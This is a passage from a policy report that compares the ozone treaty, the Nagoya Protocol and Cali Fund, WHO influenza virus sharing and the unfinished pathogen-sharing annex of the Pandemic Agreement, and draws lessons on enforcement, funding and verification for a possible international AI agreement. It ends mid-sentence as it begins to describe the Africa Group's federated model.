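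This loss grows as more countries join, since the market outside the treaty shrinks. Beyond some point, staying out costs more than complying, so the remaining countries have good reason to join quickly. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* calls this a tipping point.

A threat like this works only if other countries believe it. Barrett argues that they believed this one because members feared leakage and so would have benefited from imposing the limits. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change allowed members to suspend a rule-breaker from trading emission permits, but suspending a large seller would have raised permit prices for countries that had done nothing wrong.

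In a chapter of Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett explains why the treaty needed the Fund as well as the trade limits. The Fund paid developing countries' incremental costs, so they lost nothing by joining, while the trade limits made them worse off if they stayed out. Without the Fund, rich countries would have been forcing poor ones to pay for a problem that the rich had mostly caused, and the threat of trade limits would have looked much less legitimate.

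By Barrett's own account, members never needed to impose the trade restrictions, which is what we would expect whether the threat was effective or unnecessary.

The main rival explanation is that CFCs were easy to replace. Industry had long insisted that no affordable alternatives existed. But in October 1986, eleven months before governments agreed the treaty, DuPont, the largest American producer, announced that it could have alternatives on the market in volume within five years. The OECD cites American case studies in which many industries eliminated CFCs faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefit than anyone had predicted. If switching was this cheap, governments may have needed little pressure to do it.

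Barrett accepts much of this and calls the starting conditions "unusually favorable". Ozone loss harmed every country, and the benefits of stopping it far exceeded the costs. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost.

But DuPont's promise depended on "appropriate incentives". Few customers would have paid more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal and cheap, so the treaty helped create the demand that made substitutes affordable. Cheap substitutes seem to be the better explanation for why compliance lasted, but they don't explain as well why China and India joined in the early 1990s, when switching still looked expensive. The Fund and the trade limits arrived at almost the same time, so the record cannot show which mattered more.

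### The CFC-11 emissions

Most of the compliance record depends on figures that governments themselves report. For CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, those figures were badly wrong.

Developing countries were due to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Scientists expected emissions to decline slowly, because old buildings and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas for decades. But by 2013 global emissions were rising, which suggested that someone was making it again, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*.

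At two monitoring stations, on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan, CFC concentrations jumped whenever polluted air from nearby industrial regions passed over, and the jumps grew larger after 2012. Stations outside Asia recorded nothing unusual. Researchers used weather data to model how plumes travel and compared the results with the measurements. The University of Bristol's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China* explains how this led them to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the surrounding area.

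*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The source of the rest remained uncertain, partly because many regions have no monitoring station nearby.

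China was receiving its HCFC payments for part of this period. The checks on those payments relied on official records of HCFC production and trade, which would not have shown a secret CFC-11 plant. Scientists in neighbouring countries detected the rise by sampling the air, which they could do without asking China's permission.

Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants, as The Conversation (2019) reported, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level. Members have been slower to close the gaps in monitoring. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, still exceed what countries report. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, members encouraged one another to share HFC-23 data voluntarily but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in the global South.

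### What AI shares with the ozone case

A few companies make advanced chips, just as a few chemical companies made CFCs, so members of an AI agreement could refuse to supply non-members. This threat could be credible for the reason Barrett gives, because a government that limits large training runs at home does not want them to move abroad. But the threat would work only if the main suppliers joined. If the United States withheld chips and models while China stayed outside the agreement, a non-member could turn to China, and could use published open-weight models in any case.

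Any trade limit would also have to be narrow. Members of the ozone treaty once planned to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts concluded that this was not feasible. Similarly, customs officers could look for AI chips and servers, but they could not tell whether an exporter had used a forbidden model to design a product.

Measurement is a bigger problem, because a training run releases no gas that a neighbour can sample. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot tell from its size whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one. Inspectors would need the host's cooperation to find out, so an AI agreement would lack an independent check like the air sampling that exposed the CFC-11 emissions.

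AI also lacks a good substitute. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but no known method gives a frontier developer the same new capabilities without the risks of building them. A less-capable state could partly replace its own programme with guaranteed access to someone else's model. A developer that stopped training could still sell its existing models, but it would have no new product line like DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. Governments also agree less about the dangers of AI than they eventually did about ozone depletion.

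The Fund's payment method would be easier to apply to AI, at least for the lighter obligations. An auditor can estimate what a chip register or an incident-reporting office costs, and a fund could pay for it in stages as inspectors confirm that it works. Compensation for giving up a large training run would be much harder to calculate, because nobody knows what the resulting model would have been worth. The ozone treaty's adjustment rule would suit training limits that members expect to lower, though frontier AI states might refuse to be bound by a change they had not ratified.

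## Genetic resources: the Nagoya Protocol and the Cali Fund

The rules on genetic resources rely on private contracts between the country that supplies a plant, animal or microbe and the company or laboratory that uses it, whereas the ozone treaty pays for a defined task from a common fund. Poorer tropical countries hold much of the world's biodiversity but have earned very little from these contracts.

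For most of the twentieth century, collectors could usually take samples home without paying anyone. The Convention on Biological Diversity changed this in 1992 by recognising that states have sovereign rights over their genetic resources. A government can decide who collects on its territory and on what terms. In exchange, it should make access easier for environmentally sound uses, and users should share their research results and any profits. In *When science meets sovereignty*, Strobeyko traces the idea to decolonisation, when newly independent states claimed permanent sovereignty over their natural resources.

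The convention has 196 parties, but the United States, which has the largest biotechnology industry, never ratified it. The convention was also hard to enforce, because a country could write strict rules for collectors but had little control over a sample once it had reached a foreign laboratory. In 2010 governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty that makes the user's country responsible for checking compliance too. It came into force in 2014.

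### One sample, from hot spring to detergent

Suppose a German company wants to search bacteria from a Kenyan hot spring for an enzyme that works in hot water. It first needs Kenya's prior informed consent, which is permission given after Kenya learns what the company plans to take and why. If a local community has an established right to grant access, the company also needs the community's consent.

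The two sides then negotiate a contract, which the protocol calls "mutually agreed terms". It might include a fee for each sample, training for Kenyan scientists and a royalty on sales. It should also cover what happens if the company passes the bacteria to someone else or finds a new use for them.

Kenya issues a permit and registers it with an online clearing-house that the convention's secretariat runs. Registration turns the permit into an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The certificate records which authority issued it, what material it covers and whether the company may use that material commercially.

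Germany, like every party to the protocol, must designate at least one checkpoint, an office that collects information on how people in the country use genetic resources. Under EU law, researchers who receive a grant to work on genetic resources must declare that they obtained them properly, and companies must do the same in the final stage of developing a product. The checkpoint reports to the clearing-house, where Kenya can compare the report with its contract. If the detergent sells well and no royalty arrives, Kenya can sue for breach of contract, probably in a foreign court.

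### Where the chain breaks

Ownership is often unclear. Several communities may claim the spring, and more than one government agency may claim the right to approve the collection. The same bacterium may also live in Ethiopia. A company can then get comparable material from whichever country sets the fewest conditions, a practice Strobeyko calls forum shopping. Supplier countries therefore compete with one another, and a country that insists on generous terms may get no contract.

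Slow permits also push users away. A university team with a two-year grant cannot wait eighteen months for permission to start. It may turn instead to culture collections or botanic gardens, which hold large stocks gathered before the rules existed. The EU's checks cover only material accessed after the protocol came into force.

If the company gets its permit, Kenya will still find it hard to track the bacteria. An enzyme can take a decade to reach the market. In that time a university may pass the bacteria to a start-up, which a larger firm then buys. Chemists may alter the enzyme until little of the original remains, and the finished detergent contains no bacteria for a customs officer to find. The checkpoint therefore relies mostly on what the company chooses to declare.

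The protocol's negotiators left the most serious break unresolved. Researchers who collect the bacteria lawfully often read their genome and post it in a public database, because many journals and funders require this. A company in Boston can then download the gene, order a synthetic copy and make the enzyme in an ordinary laboratory microbe. Because the company never handles the Kenyan sample, rules written for physical material may not apply to it. Even a company that wants to pay may not know whom to pay, since a single database search can compare one gene with millions of sequences from around the world.

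### What the protocol has produced

The Nagoya Protocol has about 140 parties. By the early 2020s, its clearing-house listed a few thousand certificates, more than half of them from India, and most parties had never issued one. Checkpoints had filed a few hundred reports at most. This gap between certificates and reports suggests that supplier countries seldom hear what happened to their material, although some gap is expected because many certificates cover research that will never lead to a product.

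Nobody keeps a global total of the money, partly because the contracts are usually confidential. In one of the better-known cases, South Africa's rooibos tea industry agreed in 2019 to pay the Khoi and San peoples for their traditional knowledge of the plant. The industry pays a levy of 1.5% of the price farmers receive, and the first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, or about $700,000.

Rooibos is easier to track than a bacterial enzyme. It grows commercially in only one part of South Africa, a small number of processors buy most of the crop, and the finished tea is recognizably rooibos. The industry therefore didn't need to trace a sample through ten years of laboratory work.

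### The dispute over sequence data

Negotiators call the contents of the databases "digital sequence information". Developing countries saw free use of it as a loophole that could make the Nagoya Protocol worthless. Many scientists feared that requiring permits for the data would close databases they use every day. Strobeyko notes that a growing number of states have claimed control over sequence data through national laws. A researcher comparing genes from fifty countries could in principle have to follow a different set of terms for each.

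Strobeyko argues that controlling access doesn't suit data that crosses borders in such volume, and proposes leaving access open and attaching standard obligations later, when a user publishes, patents or sells something. The proposal is for pathogen data, but the reasoning also applies to data on a detergent enzyme. This approach still requires some tracing, though less than Nagoya does.

In 2022 the convention's parties agreed to create a global fund for benefits from sequence data, and in November 2024, in Cali, Colombia, they settled how it would work. The Cali Fund began operating in February 2025. The parties ask companies to pay if they belong to a sector that benefits from such data, without trying to establish which company used which sequence. These sectors include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding.

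### The formula

The fund asks each large company for 1% of its profits or 0.1% of its revenue. A drug company with $10 billion in sales and $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million on the first basis and $10 million on the second. Under the 2024 decision of the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a company is large enough to contribute if it exceeds at least two of these thresholds:

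- $20 million in total assets
- $50 million in sales
- $5 million in profit

Universities and public research institutes don't have to pay. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities.

The decision does not bind companies. It says that they "should" contribute and describes the rates as indicative. It invites governments to encourage payment through their own laws or policies but doesn't oblige them to. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) acknowledged the non-binding elements but presented the agreement as progress on equity.

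### Who has paid

The Cali Fund's designers had suggested it might receive $1 billion a year. By October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI gave $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian firm E-BIOM gave $1,085. Two other companies had pledged $3,571 between them.

The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows that by the end of 2025, its first year, the Cali Fund had received $1,000 from its only contributor and earned $7 in interest. After paying a $10 administration fee, it had $997 left and had distributed nothing.

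Competition explains much of this. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, told The Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law encouraging contributions or was discussing one.

Companies also worry, reasonably, about paying twice. A contributor is meant to receive a certificate showing that it has shared benefits from sequence data, but a country with its own rules might still demand payment. *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* (Ramakrishnan, 2024) describes how India secured changes in the final hours at Cali that helped developing countries preserve their sovereign rights over genetic resources. Those governments had good reason to keep their national claims because the fund's income was uncertain,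 but the claims make paying into the fund less valuable to companies.

The drug industry objects to the design itself. Its international federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use sequence data to discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports from documents that the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The federation has an obvious interest in paying less, but its complaint has some merit. A levy on a whole company's profits will charge some firms that gain little from sequence data from nature. Charging only for products that relied on the data would require tracing its use, which the fund was meant to avoid.

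Negotiators returned to the subject in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The conference president's draft decision for the Convention on Biological Diversity, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirmed the two rates and asked for views on charging by product or service instead. It also asked governments what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means, twenty months after the fund opened. The draft would let the fund's steering committee distribute money early, under a detailed formula, once the fund held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

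The countries at Yerevan approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), but they do not meet again until 2028. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, warned that the mechanism could become another way to extract genetic resources from the global South without consent or a fair return.

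Landry cautions that the small receipts alone don't prove the fund has failed. Twenty months is a short time, and a few national laws could quickly increase payments. But companies already know the rates and which sectors they apply to, and almost none has paid, so time alone seems unlikely to increase payments.

### The Plant Treaty's common pool

Agriculture has had a pooled system for much longer. In 2001, governments adopted a common pool under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, usually called the Plant Treaty. The pool covers 64 food and forage crops, including wheat, rice and maize. A breeder who wants seeds from it signs a standard contract, with the same terms for every user, and doesn't have to negotiate with the country where the seeds originated.

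Gene banks have sent out millions of seed samples through the pool, but it has been far less successful at raising money. A breeder who sells a new variety containing material from the pool must pay 0.77% of sales if a patent or other restriction prevents others from freely using the variety for research and breeding. Otherwise, payment is voluntary. Breeding takes years, and companies can often avoid the charge by getting seeds elsewhere. The first commercial user to pay under these terms was the vegetable seed company Nunhems, which paid about $119,000 in 2018. Most of the money in the treaty's benefit-sharing fund has come from governments.

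Members have tried to replace this with a subscription, under which a company would pay a small share of its seed sales each year for access to the whole pool. A subscription would remove the need to trace which seeds went into which variety. Talks on new payment terms failed in 2019, partly over sequence data, and members failed to agree again in Lima in November 2025.

### Consequences for an AI agreement

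Kenya's difficulty in monitoring how its bacteria are used would recur in any AI agreement whose obligations depended on how someone used a model. If a government received a copy of a model's weights and promised to use it only in hospitals, the provider would be no better able to monitor its use than Kenya is to monitor the German laboratory. A hosted service would avoid this problem. As with the sequence databases, conditions on access to open-weight models have little force once a free copy exists.

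Obligations are easier to enforce when they apply to something officials can count at a point where few people handle it, such as rooibos at the processors or advanced chips at the point of sale. This gives a register of chips an initial advantage over a promise about how models are used.

The Nagoya record is discouraging for less-capable states that hope to bargain with their data. Supplier countries had a legal right to their genetic resources and the backing of a nearly universal convention, but they still lost most of their leverage once digital sequence data could replace physical samples. A government that has data AI developers want would do better to agree terms before releasing it than to claim a share of the revenue afterwards.

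Funds raise much more when payment is compulsory. The ozone fund, which has an agreed scale of contributions, has drawn billions of dollars in pledges. The first payment from South Africa's rooibos levy was roughly a hundred times what the Cali Fund has collected worldwide. The comparison is rough because these payments differ in purpose, but an AI company asked to share revenue voluntarily would worry, as drug and cosmetics companies do now, that its competitors would not pay. If less-capable states are to accept inspections in return for a share of AI revenues, the frontier AI states will need to collect the money by law.

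## Influenza viruses in return for vaccines

In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). Health agencies and vaccine makers everywhere needed those viruses, which gave Indonesia leverage that few suppliers of genetic resources have had. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Under it, manufacturers promise WHO part of their future pandemic vaccine and pay towards its influenza work every year. These payments have been far more reliable than those to the Cali Fund, but the vaccine promises are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011.

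### Indonesia's refusal

Influenza viruses change constantly, so scientists need fresh samples to judge how dangerous a strain has become and to make a vaccine that matches it. From the 1950s, national laboratories sent samples to a WHO network for free, without any treaty. The network then supplied viruses to vaccine companies, also for free.

In 2006 Indonesia had more H5N1 infections and deaths than any other country. An Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given WHO, but it was too expensive for use in Indonesia, the virologist Malik Peiris said in *One world, one health*. WHO also acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified H5N1 samples from the network without the consent of the countries that supplied them, as Fidler recounts in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008).

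Indonesia based its legal argument on the Convention on Biological Diversity, claiming that its rights over genetic resources extended to viruses found on its territory. Fidler finds the claim to sovereignty plausible, because no treaty then in force obliged Indonesia to share samples. But he thinks the convention was the wrong model, because it rewards countries for conserving plants and animals, whereas Indonesia had not cultivated H5N1 and wanted to get rid of it. The United States argued that new international health regulations, due to take effect in June 2007, required countries to share viruses "without preconditions", although the regulations mention only "public health information".

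In March 2007, the United States and Japan offered $18 million to six developing countries, including Indonesia, for vaccine factories and a stockpile, but Indonesia still refused to share its virus samples. In May, WHO's members asked its director-general to work out fairer terms. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, though the main dispute remained unresolved, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

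Indonesia's leverage depended on having viruses other countries could not easily get elsewhere. Brazil was less successful with Zika a decade later. The virus spread to Puerto Rico while Brazil's lawyers were still negotiating terms for samples, as Eccleston-Turner and Rourke describe in *Arguments Against the Inequitable Distribution of Vaccines* (2021).

### Late donations in 2009

Negotiators were still working on the framework when another influenza virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009. According to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, samples arrived within days at the laboratories that prepare vaccine strains. But CDC, the American public health agency, cites a finding that the first US doses arrived about 26 weeks after the decision to start making vaccine, and that most vaccination came after illness had peaked.

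Rich countries had already ordered most of the early supply. In September 2009 the United States promised to give 10% of its vaccine to other countries. In October, with production behind schedule, it said it would vaccinate Americans at high risk before donating doses. Australia told CSL, the company whose H5N1 vaccine had angered Indonesia, to meet domestic orders before exporting doses to the United States. WHO sent about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but deliveries began only in January 2010.

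A donor that waits for a pandemic has to decide how much to give away just when its own citizens are demanding vaccine. The framework is meant to avoid this by having manufacturers commit a percentage of "real-time" production in advance, so that WHO receives its share as the vaccine is made.

### Two contracts and an annual payment

The framework is a non-binding resolution of WHO's members, but the contracts that put it into practice are binding. *What Are the Options?* (Rizk, Strobeyko and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard contracts.

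The first governs transfers within the laboratory network. When a national laboratory finds an influenza virus that could cause a human pandemic, it sends a sample to a more specialised laboratory, which studies the virus and may prepare a strain suitable for vaccine production. The framework does not cover seasonal influenza viruses.

The second contract applies when a virus leaves the network. The recipient signs it with WHO, and what it owes depends on what it makes:

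- A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer must choose at least two of six options. It can donate part of its output, reserve part for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
- A manufacturer of diagnostic kits or other pandemic products must choose one option, such as donating kits or training laboratory staff.
- A university or other research body need only consider contributing. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 76 such agreements, and 29 of the institutions offered something anyway.

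The model text suggests that a vaccine maker donate at least 10% of its production or reserve at least 10% for WHO, with some room to negotiate. Many manufacturers have settled on a total of 10%, donating 8% and reserving 2%, according to Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*. Rizk and colleagues cite a review of 14 contracts in which every company offered products rather than licences to its technology. Developing countries that wanted to make their own vaccine therefore gained little from these contracts.

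WHO originally expected recipients to sign a contract before they got a virus, but this delayed urgent work. Laboratories can now send the virus with a notice saying that the recipient must sign a contract, and negotiations continue after the virus arrives. An online register tracks each shipment. WHO and the manufacturers review their contracts at least every four years.

Companies that use the network also make an annual payment, the Partnership Contribution. The amount depends on their sales of seasonal influenza products, so WHO doesn't have to trace which virus led to which vaccine. The money pays for preparedness, pandemic response and the framework's secretariat, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025). In 2012 WHO's executive board capped the secretariat's share at 10% and split the rest roughly 70 to 30 between preparedness and a reserve for a pandemic.

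### How much the companies have promised

WHO signed eight new contracts with manufacturers in 2025, bringing the total to 19, according to its *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026). The contracts cover more than 900 million vaccine doses. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that this is about 11% of future pandemic production, and that the contracts also cover 250,000 diagnostic kits and up to five million courses of antivirals.

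The figure of 900 million doses looks optimistic. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025) quotes a WHO estimate that the world could make 8.26 billion doses of pandemic vaccine in the best case and 4.13 billion in a moderate one. Eleven per cent of 8.26 billion is about 909 million, so WHO's figure seems to be based on the best case. In the moderate case, its share would be about 454 million doses. An H5N1 vaccine would probably require two doses per person, so that share would cover about 227 million people. That would protect health workers and many of the most vulnerable people in poorer countries, but most people there would have to wait.

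The annual payments are easier to verify. Morich and colleagues report that companies have paid $355 million since 2012, or 97% of what WHO expected. Payments averaged about $28 million a year and rose to $33.7 million starting in 2025, or less than 0.4% of the estimated $9 billion market for seasonal influenza vaccine.

### Why manufacturers pay

*Balancing Innovation and Equity* says these payments are voluntary, although most manufacturers make them. This complicates the lesson of the Cali Fund by showing that payments can be reliable even when no law requires them.

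The influenza industry is unusually well suited to this kind of arrangement. It has only about 30 bulk vaccine manufacturers, so WHO can easily identify who should pay. Those companies also rely on the network every year, since its laboratories process more than 12 million samples annually and help choose the strains for seasonal vaccines. Because their main product depends on these laboratories, vaccine makers have a strong reason to stay on good terms with them, whereas a cosmetics company that ignores the Cali Fund can still download gene sequences.

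Seasonal influenza also gives companies a steady income they can pay from. Morich and colleagues point out that most other dangerous pathogens have no such market between outbreaks. But steady sales alone aren't enough. Users of the Plant Treaty's seed pool contributed only $0.8 million in 16 years, about what influenza companies now pay WHO in nine days.

Poorer countries have therefore received support before any pandemic. WHO counts 86 countries that have been given it. In Myanmar the money helped pay for an early-warning system in areas affected by conflict, according to WHO's *PIP Update January* (2025). Of 48 countries that received funding, half approved COVID-19 vaccines through collaborative procedures, and *Balancing Innovation and Equity* treats this as a good basis for faster approvals in future. But manufacturers complain that WHO gives too little weight to their advice and that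 its reports make it hard to tell how much better prepared countries have become.

### Delivery in a real pandemic

*Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* calls the 900 million doses promised to WHO a "virtual" stockpile, because manufacturers can make a matching vaccine only once they know which virus is spreading. WHO would then have to get the doses out of countries that were themselves short of vaccine.

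During COVID-19, 104 countries restricted exports of vaccines or the materials for making them. India limited its vaccine exports when infections surged at home, and the EU authorised exports only if they did not threaten its own advance orders. Companies have promised WHO up to 15% of their output, and *Balancing Innovation and Equity* doubts that a company could export that much under similar pressure. One of its authors works for the vaccine maker Sanofi and the other used to work for a competitor, so both have some interest in stressing how hard the commitments would be to meet. But governments did block exports in 2021, and WHO's contracts with companies do not prevent governments from doing so again.

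The contracts may also let manufacturers avoid their obligations. Michelle Rourke found that some define force majeure, an event that excuses a party from performing a contract, broadly enough to include pandemic influenza. A manufacturer could therefore be excused in the very situation for which WHO signed the contract. Outsiders can't tell how serious this is because many of the details are in confidential term sheets. Some contracts provide for arbitration of disputes, and others only for non-binding conciliation. Morich and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect WHO to regularly bring cases against wealthy companies.

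Eccleston-Turner and Rourke argue that the manufacturers had more bargaining power from the start. WHO is one of many possible customers for a scarce product, and a company that dislikes WHO's terms can sell elsewhere. Richer governments similarly made their own deals with COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers, which reduced the supply available to COVAX, the scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries.

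### Sequence data and free-riding

The second contract covers only physical viruses, so a company that builds a vaccine from a published sequence may never have to sign it. The Nagoya Protocol leaves a similar gap for sequence data.

This matters less for influenza than for most diseases. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* (Hampton, 2023) notes that all the major influenza vaccine makers had already signed, and that their obligations hold even if they later work only from sequences. The gap therefore matters mainly for new companies and future renegotiations. It is a greater concern in the wider pathogen talks, where some negotiators doubt that access is enough of an incentive when companies can get the material elsewhere (*Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes*, 2026).

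Countries can free-ride too. WHO will distribute vaccine according to risk and need, so a country that withholds its viruses may still receive doses. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke argue that this makes the reward for sharing too weak. They would separate the two, so that countries share viruses as a common resource and receive vaccines because their people need them. This principle is more humane, and WHO could hardly deny people vaccine because their government had withheld a sample. But before 2007 countries shared viruses freely and were promised nothing in return, and manufacturers committed vaccine only after Indonesia refused to share.

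### An emergency contract for AI

An AI agreement could borrow the idea of signing contracts with companies before a crisis. An international body might contract with frontier developers for a fixed percentage of the computing capacity on which they run their models. If AI-assisted attacks hit hospitals or power grids in several countries, defenders there could use that capacity at once. A percentage, unlike a fixed quantity, would grow with the company's business. The contract should specify who declares an emergency and bar developers from using that emergency as an excuse to withhold the capacity.

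It is less clear why AI companies would sign. Vaccine makers needed viruses and the laboratories that studied them, but most less-capable states would have little leverage over a frontier developer unless they negotiated as a single market.

An incident report is probably the closest thing these states have to a virus sample, since both can give other countries early warning of a danger. Indonesia's refusal shows the risk of trading such warnings for benefits. A government unhappy with its access to models could withhold reports of a serious failure until it got better terms. It would be safer to require incident reports from every member unconditionally and to tie the benefits to obligations such as a chip register, where a few months' delay would do less harm.

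Even a well-drafted contract binds only the company. The American export-control order of June 2026 showed that a government can stop a developer from serving customers abroad, and in an emergency it might also want the computing capacity for itself. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* suggests that governments agree in advance to exempt certain vaccine exports from emergency restrictions. The home governments of AI companies could make a similar promise in the agreement. They could still break it, but they would then be breaking their own commitment rather than overriding a company's.

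WHO can also spread its risk among vaccine makers in several countries, but most frontier AI companies are in the United States and China. Recipients would therefore be safer with some capacity already in place, such as a local data centre running a model whose weights they hold.

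## The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished pathogen-sharing annex

On 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. They left the hardest question, what countries should receive for sharing dangerous pathogens, to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" (PABS), which they still haven't finished. Countries can't sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. At least sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, according to *Negotiating Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS)*.

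Holding back a whole treaty for one annex is unusual. It means developing countries cannot be bound to share pathogens before the terms of payment are settled. But it also delays the rest of the treaty, including its provisions on wild animal markets and deforestation, which have little to do with vaccines.

### The missed deadline

A working group open to all WHO members began work on the annex in July 2025. In August, members submitted 17 proposals reflecting the views of about 100 countries, and in October the six-person panel steering the talks produced a seven-page draft. Delegations spent the next two meetings putting back whatever they thought the panel had left out, and the draft grew to 37 pages (Morich, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement on Hold*).

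The group was supposed to finish by the May 2026 World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members. A session in March and an extra one that closed on 1 May both ended without an agreed text, and WHO (2026) announced that day that members needed more time. On 22 May the assembly gave them another year, with the option of a special session if they finished sooner. In July, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reported that many members thought they could still finish in 2026 (Cullinan, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*, 2026). The ninth meeting ended on 13 November, and members recommitted to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

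The talks have made some progress. Most delegations now accept that laboratories should tag each genetic sequence with a permanent identifier. Under the May decision, negotiators are also to seek agreement on legally binding contracts, which developing countries had wanted. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* reports both points, but also a "near total absence" of agreed text in the draft.

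### What manufacturers would owe

Article 12 of the agreement already sets the main contribution manufacturers would make in return for access to pathogens. In a "pandemic emergency", the higher of WHO's two alert levels, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests it makes for the pathogen, as it makes them. It must donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20% at "affordable" prices. A company that made 500 million doses would donate at least 50 million and reserve up to 50 million more for WHO to buy. The 20% target is about twice the share that many influenza vaccine makers have promised under the 2011 framework.

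The lower alert level is a public health emergency of international concern. WHO declared one for mpox in 2024 and another for an outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola in central Africa in May 2026. For such emergencies, Article 12 sets no percentages and requires only that the annex include "options regarding access" to products (as quoted in Love 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). Neither outbreak would have triggered the 20% target, although a small stock of vaccine might do the most good early in an outbreak.

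"Participating" manufacturers are those that sign a contract with WHO. Article 12 leaves the annex to settle who has to sign and when. *The World Health Organization's Emerging Pathogen Access System* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm Covington, mentions marketing approval and patent filing as possible times for signing. It also points out that nobody has defined "affordable". A company would reasonably want that definition before promising a tenth of its output at an affordable price.

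Governments also disagree about what users should pay. Some want payments to cover only the cost of running the system, while others want a share of the revenue from products developed with shared pathogens. A subscription fee attracted some early support at informal meetings before the July 2026 round, according to *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes*.

### The blocs

The Africa Group and the Group for Equity speak for most developing countries. Together with Egypt, Libya, Somalia and Sudan, they represent more than 80 countries and about three-quarters of the world's people, according to *WHO: Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026). Both writers work for the Third World Network, a campaign group that largely shares these countries' position.

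In December 2025 these countries presented draft standard contracts. The contracts would require anyone who received a sample or used a sequence to register by name and accept the same terms, including benefit-sharing. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* explains that registration matters to them because, when a database allows anonymous downloads, a drug company and a public health institute can take the same sequence and leave no record of who has it.

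Their distrust comes from COVID-19. Caribbean governments told the July meeting that small island states had shared viruses and sequences promptly but were among the last to get vaccines because they had little money to spend. When scientists in Botswana and South Africa reported the Omicron variant in late 2021, other countries closed their borders to travellers from both within days. Botswana's former president, Mokgweetsi Masisi, and the head of the AIDS Healthcare Foundation describe this in *An Equitable Pandemic Agreement is a Global Public Good* (Masisi and Weinstein, 2026). They complain that sharing pathogens is becoming mandatory while rich countries keep the duty to give something back "soft".

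The European Union and countries with large drug industries want sequence data to stay open and prefer flexible, voluntary commitments from companies. They argue that rigid obligations could hinder scientific collaboration and discourage investment in pandemic products, which may never earn much. The EU has softened its position slightly and now accepts some structured benefit-sharing in the lower-level emergencies as well, according to Health Policy Watch.

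Even the duty to report a pathogen has become part of the bargaining. In September 2026, many developed countries wanted governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The EU worried that a government might not report a pathogen if nobody was in immediate danger. Other governments replied that a risk assessment should come first, because scientists sometimes find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens no one. One developing-country delegate said their country would accept no obligation to share while rich countries refused to provide benefits early in an outbreak.

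### The federated model

At the July meeting, each side presented a full design. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a Geneva Telegram from Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes both as using a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, including existing sequence databases that WHO recognises, and relying on binding contracts. They differ over where samples and data should be kept, on what terms countries share them, and when a user's obligations begin.

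The Africa Group calls its design *The Federated Model* (2026). If doctors in Uganda found a new virus, it would work like this:

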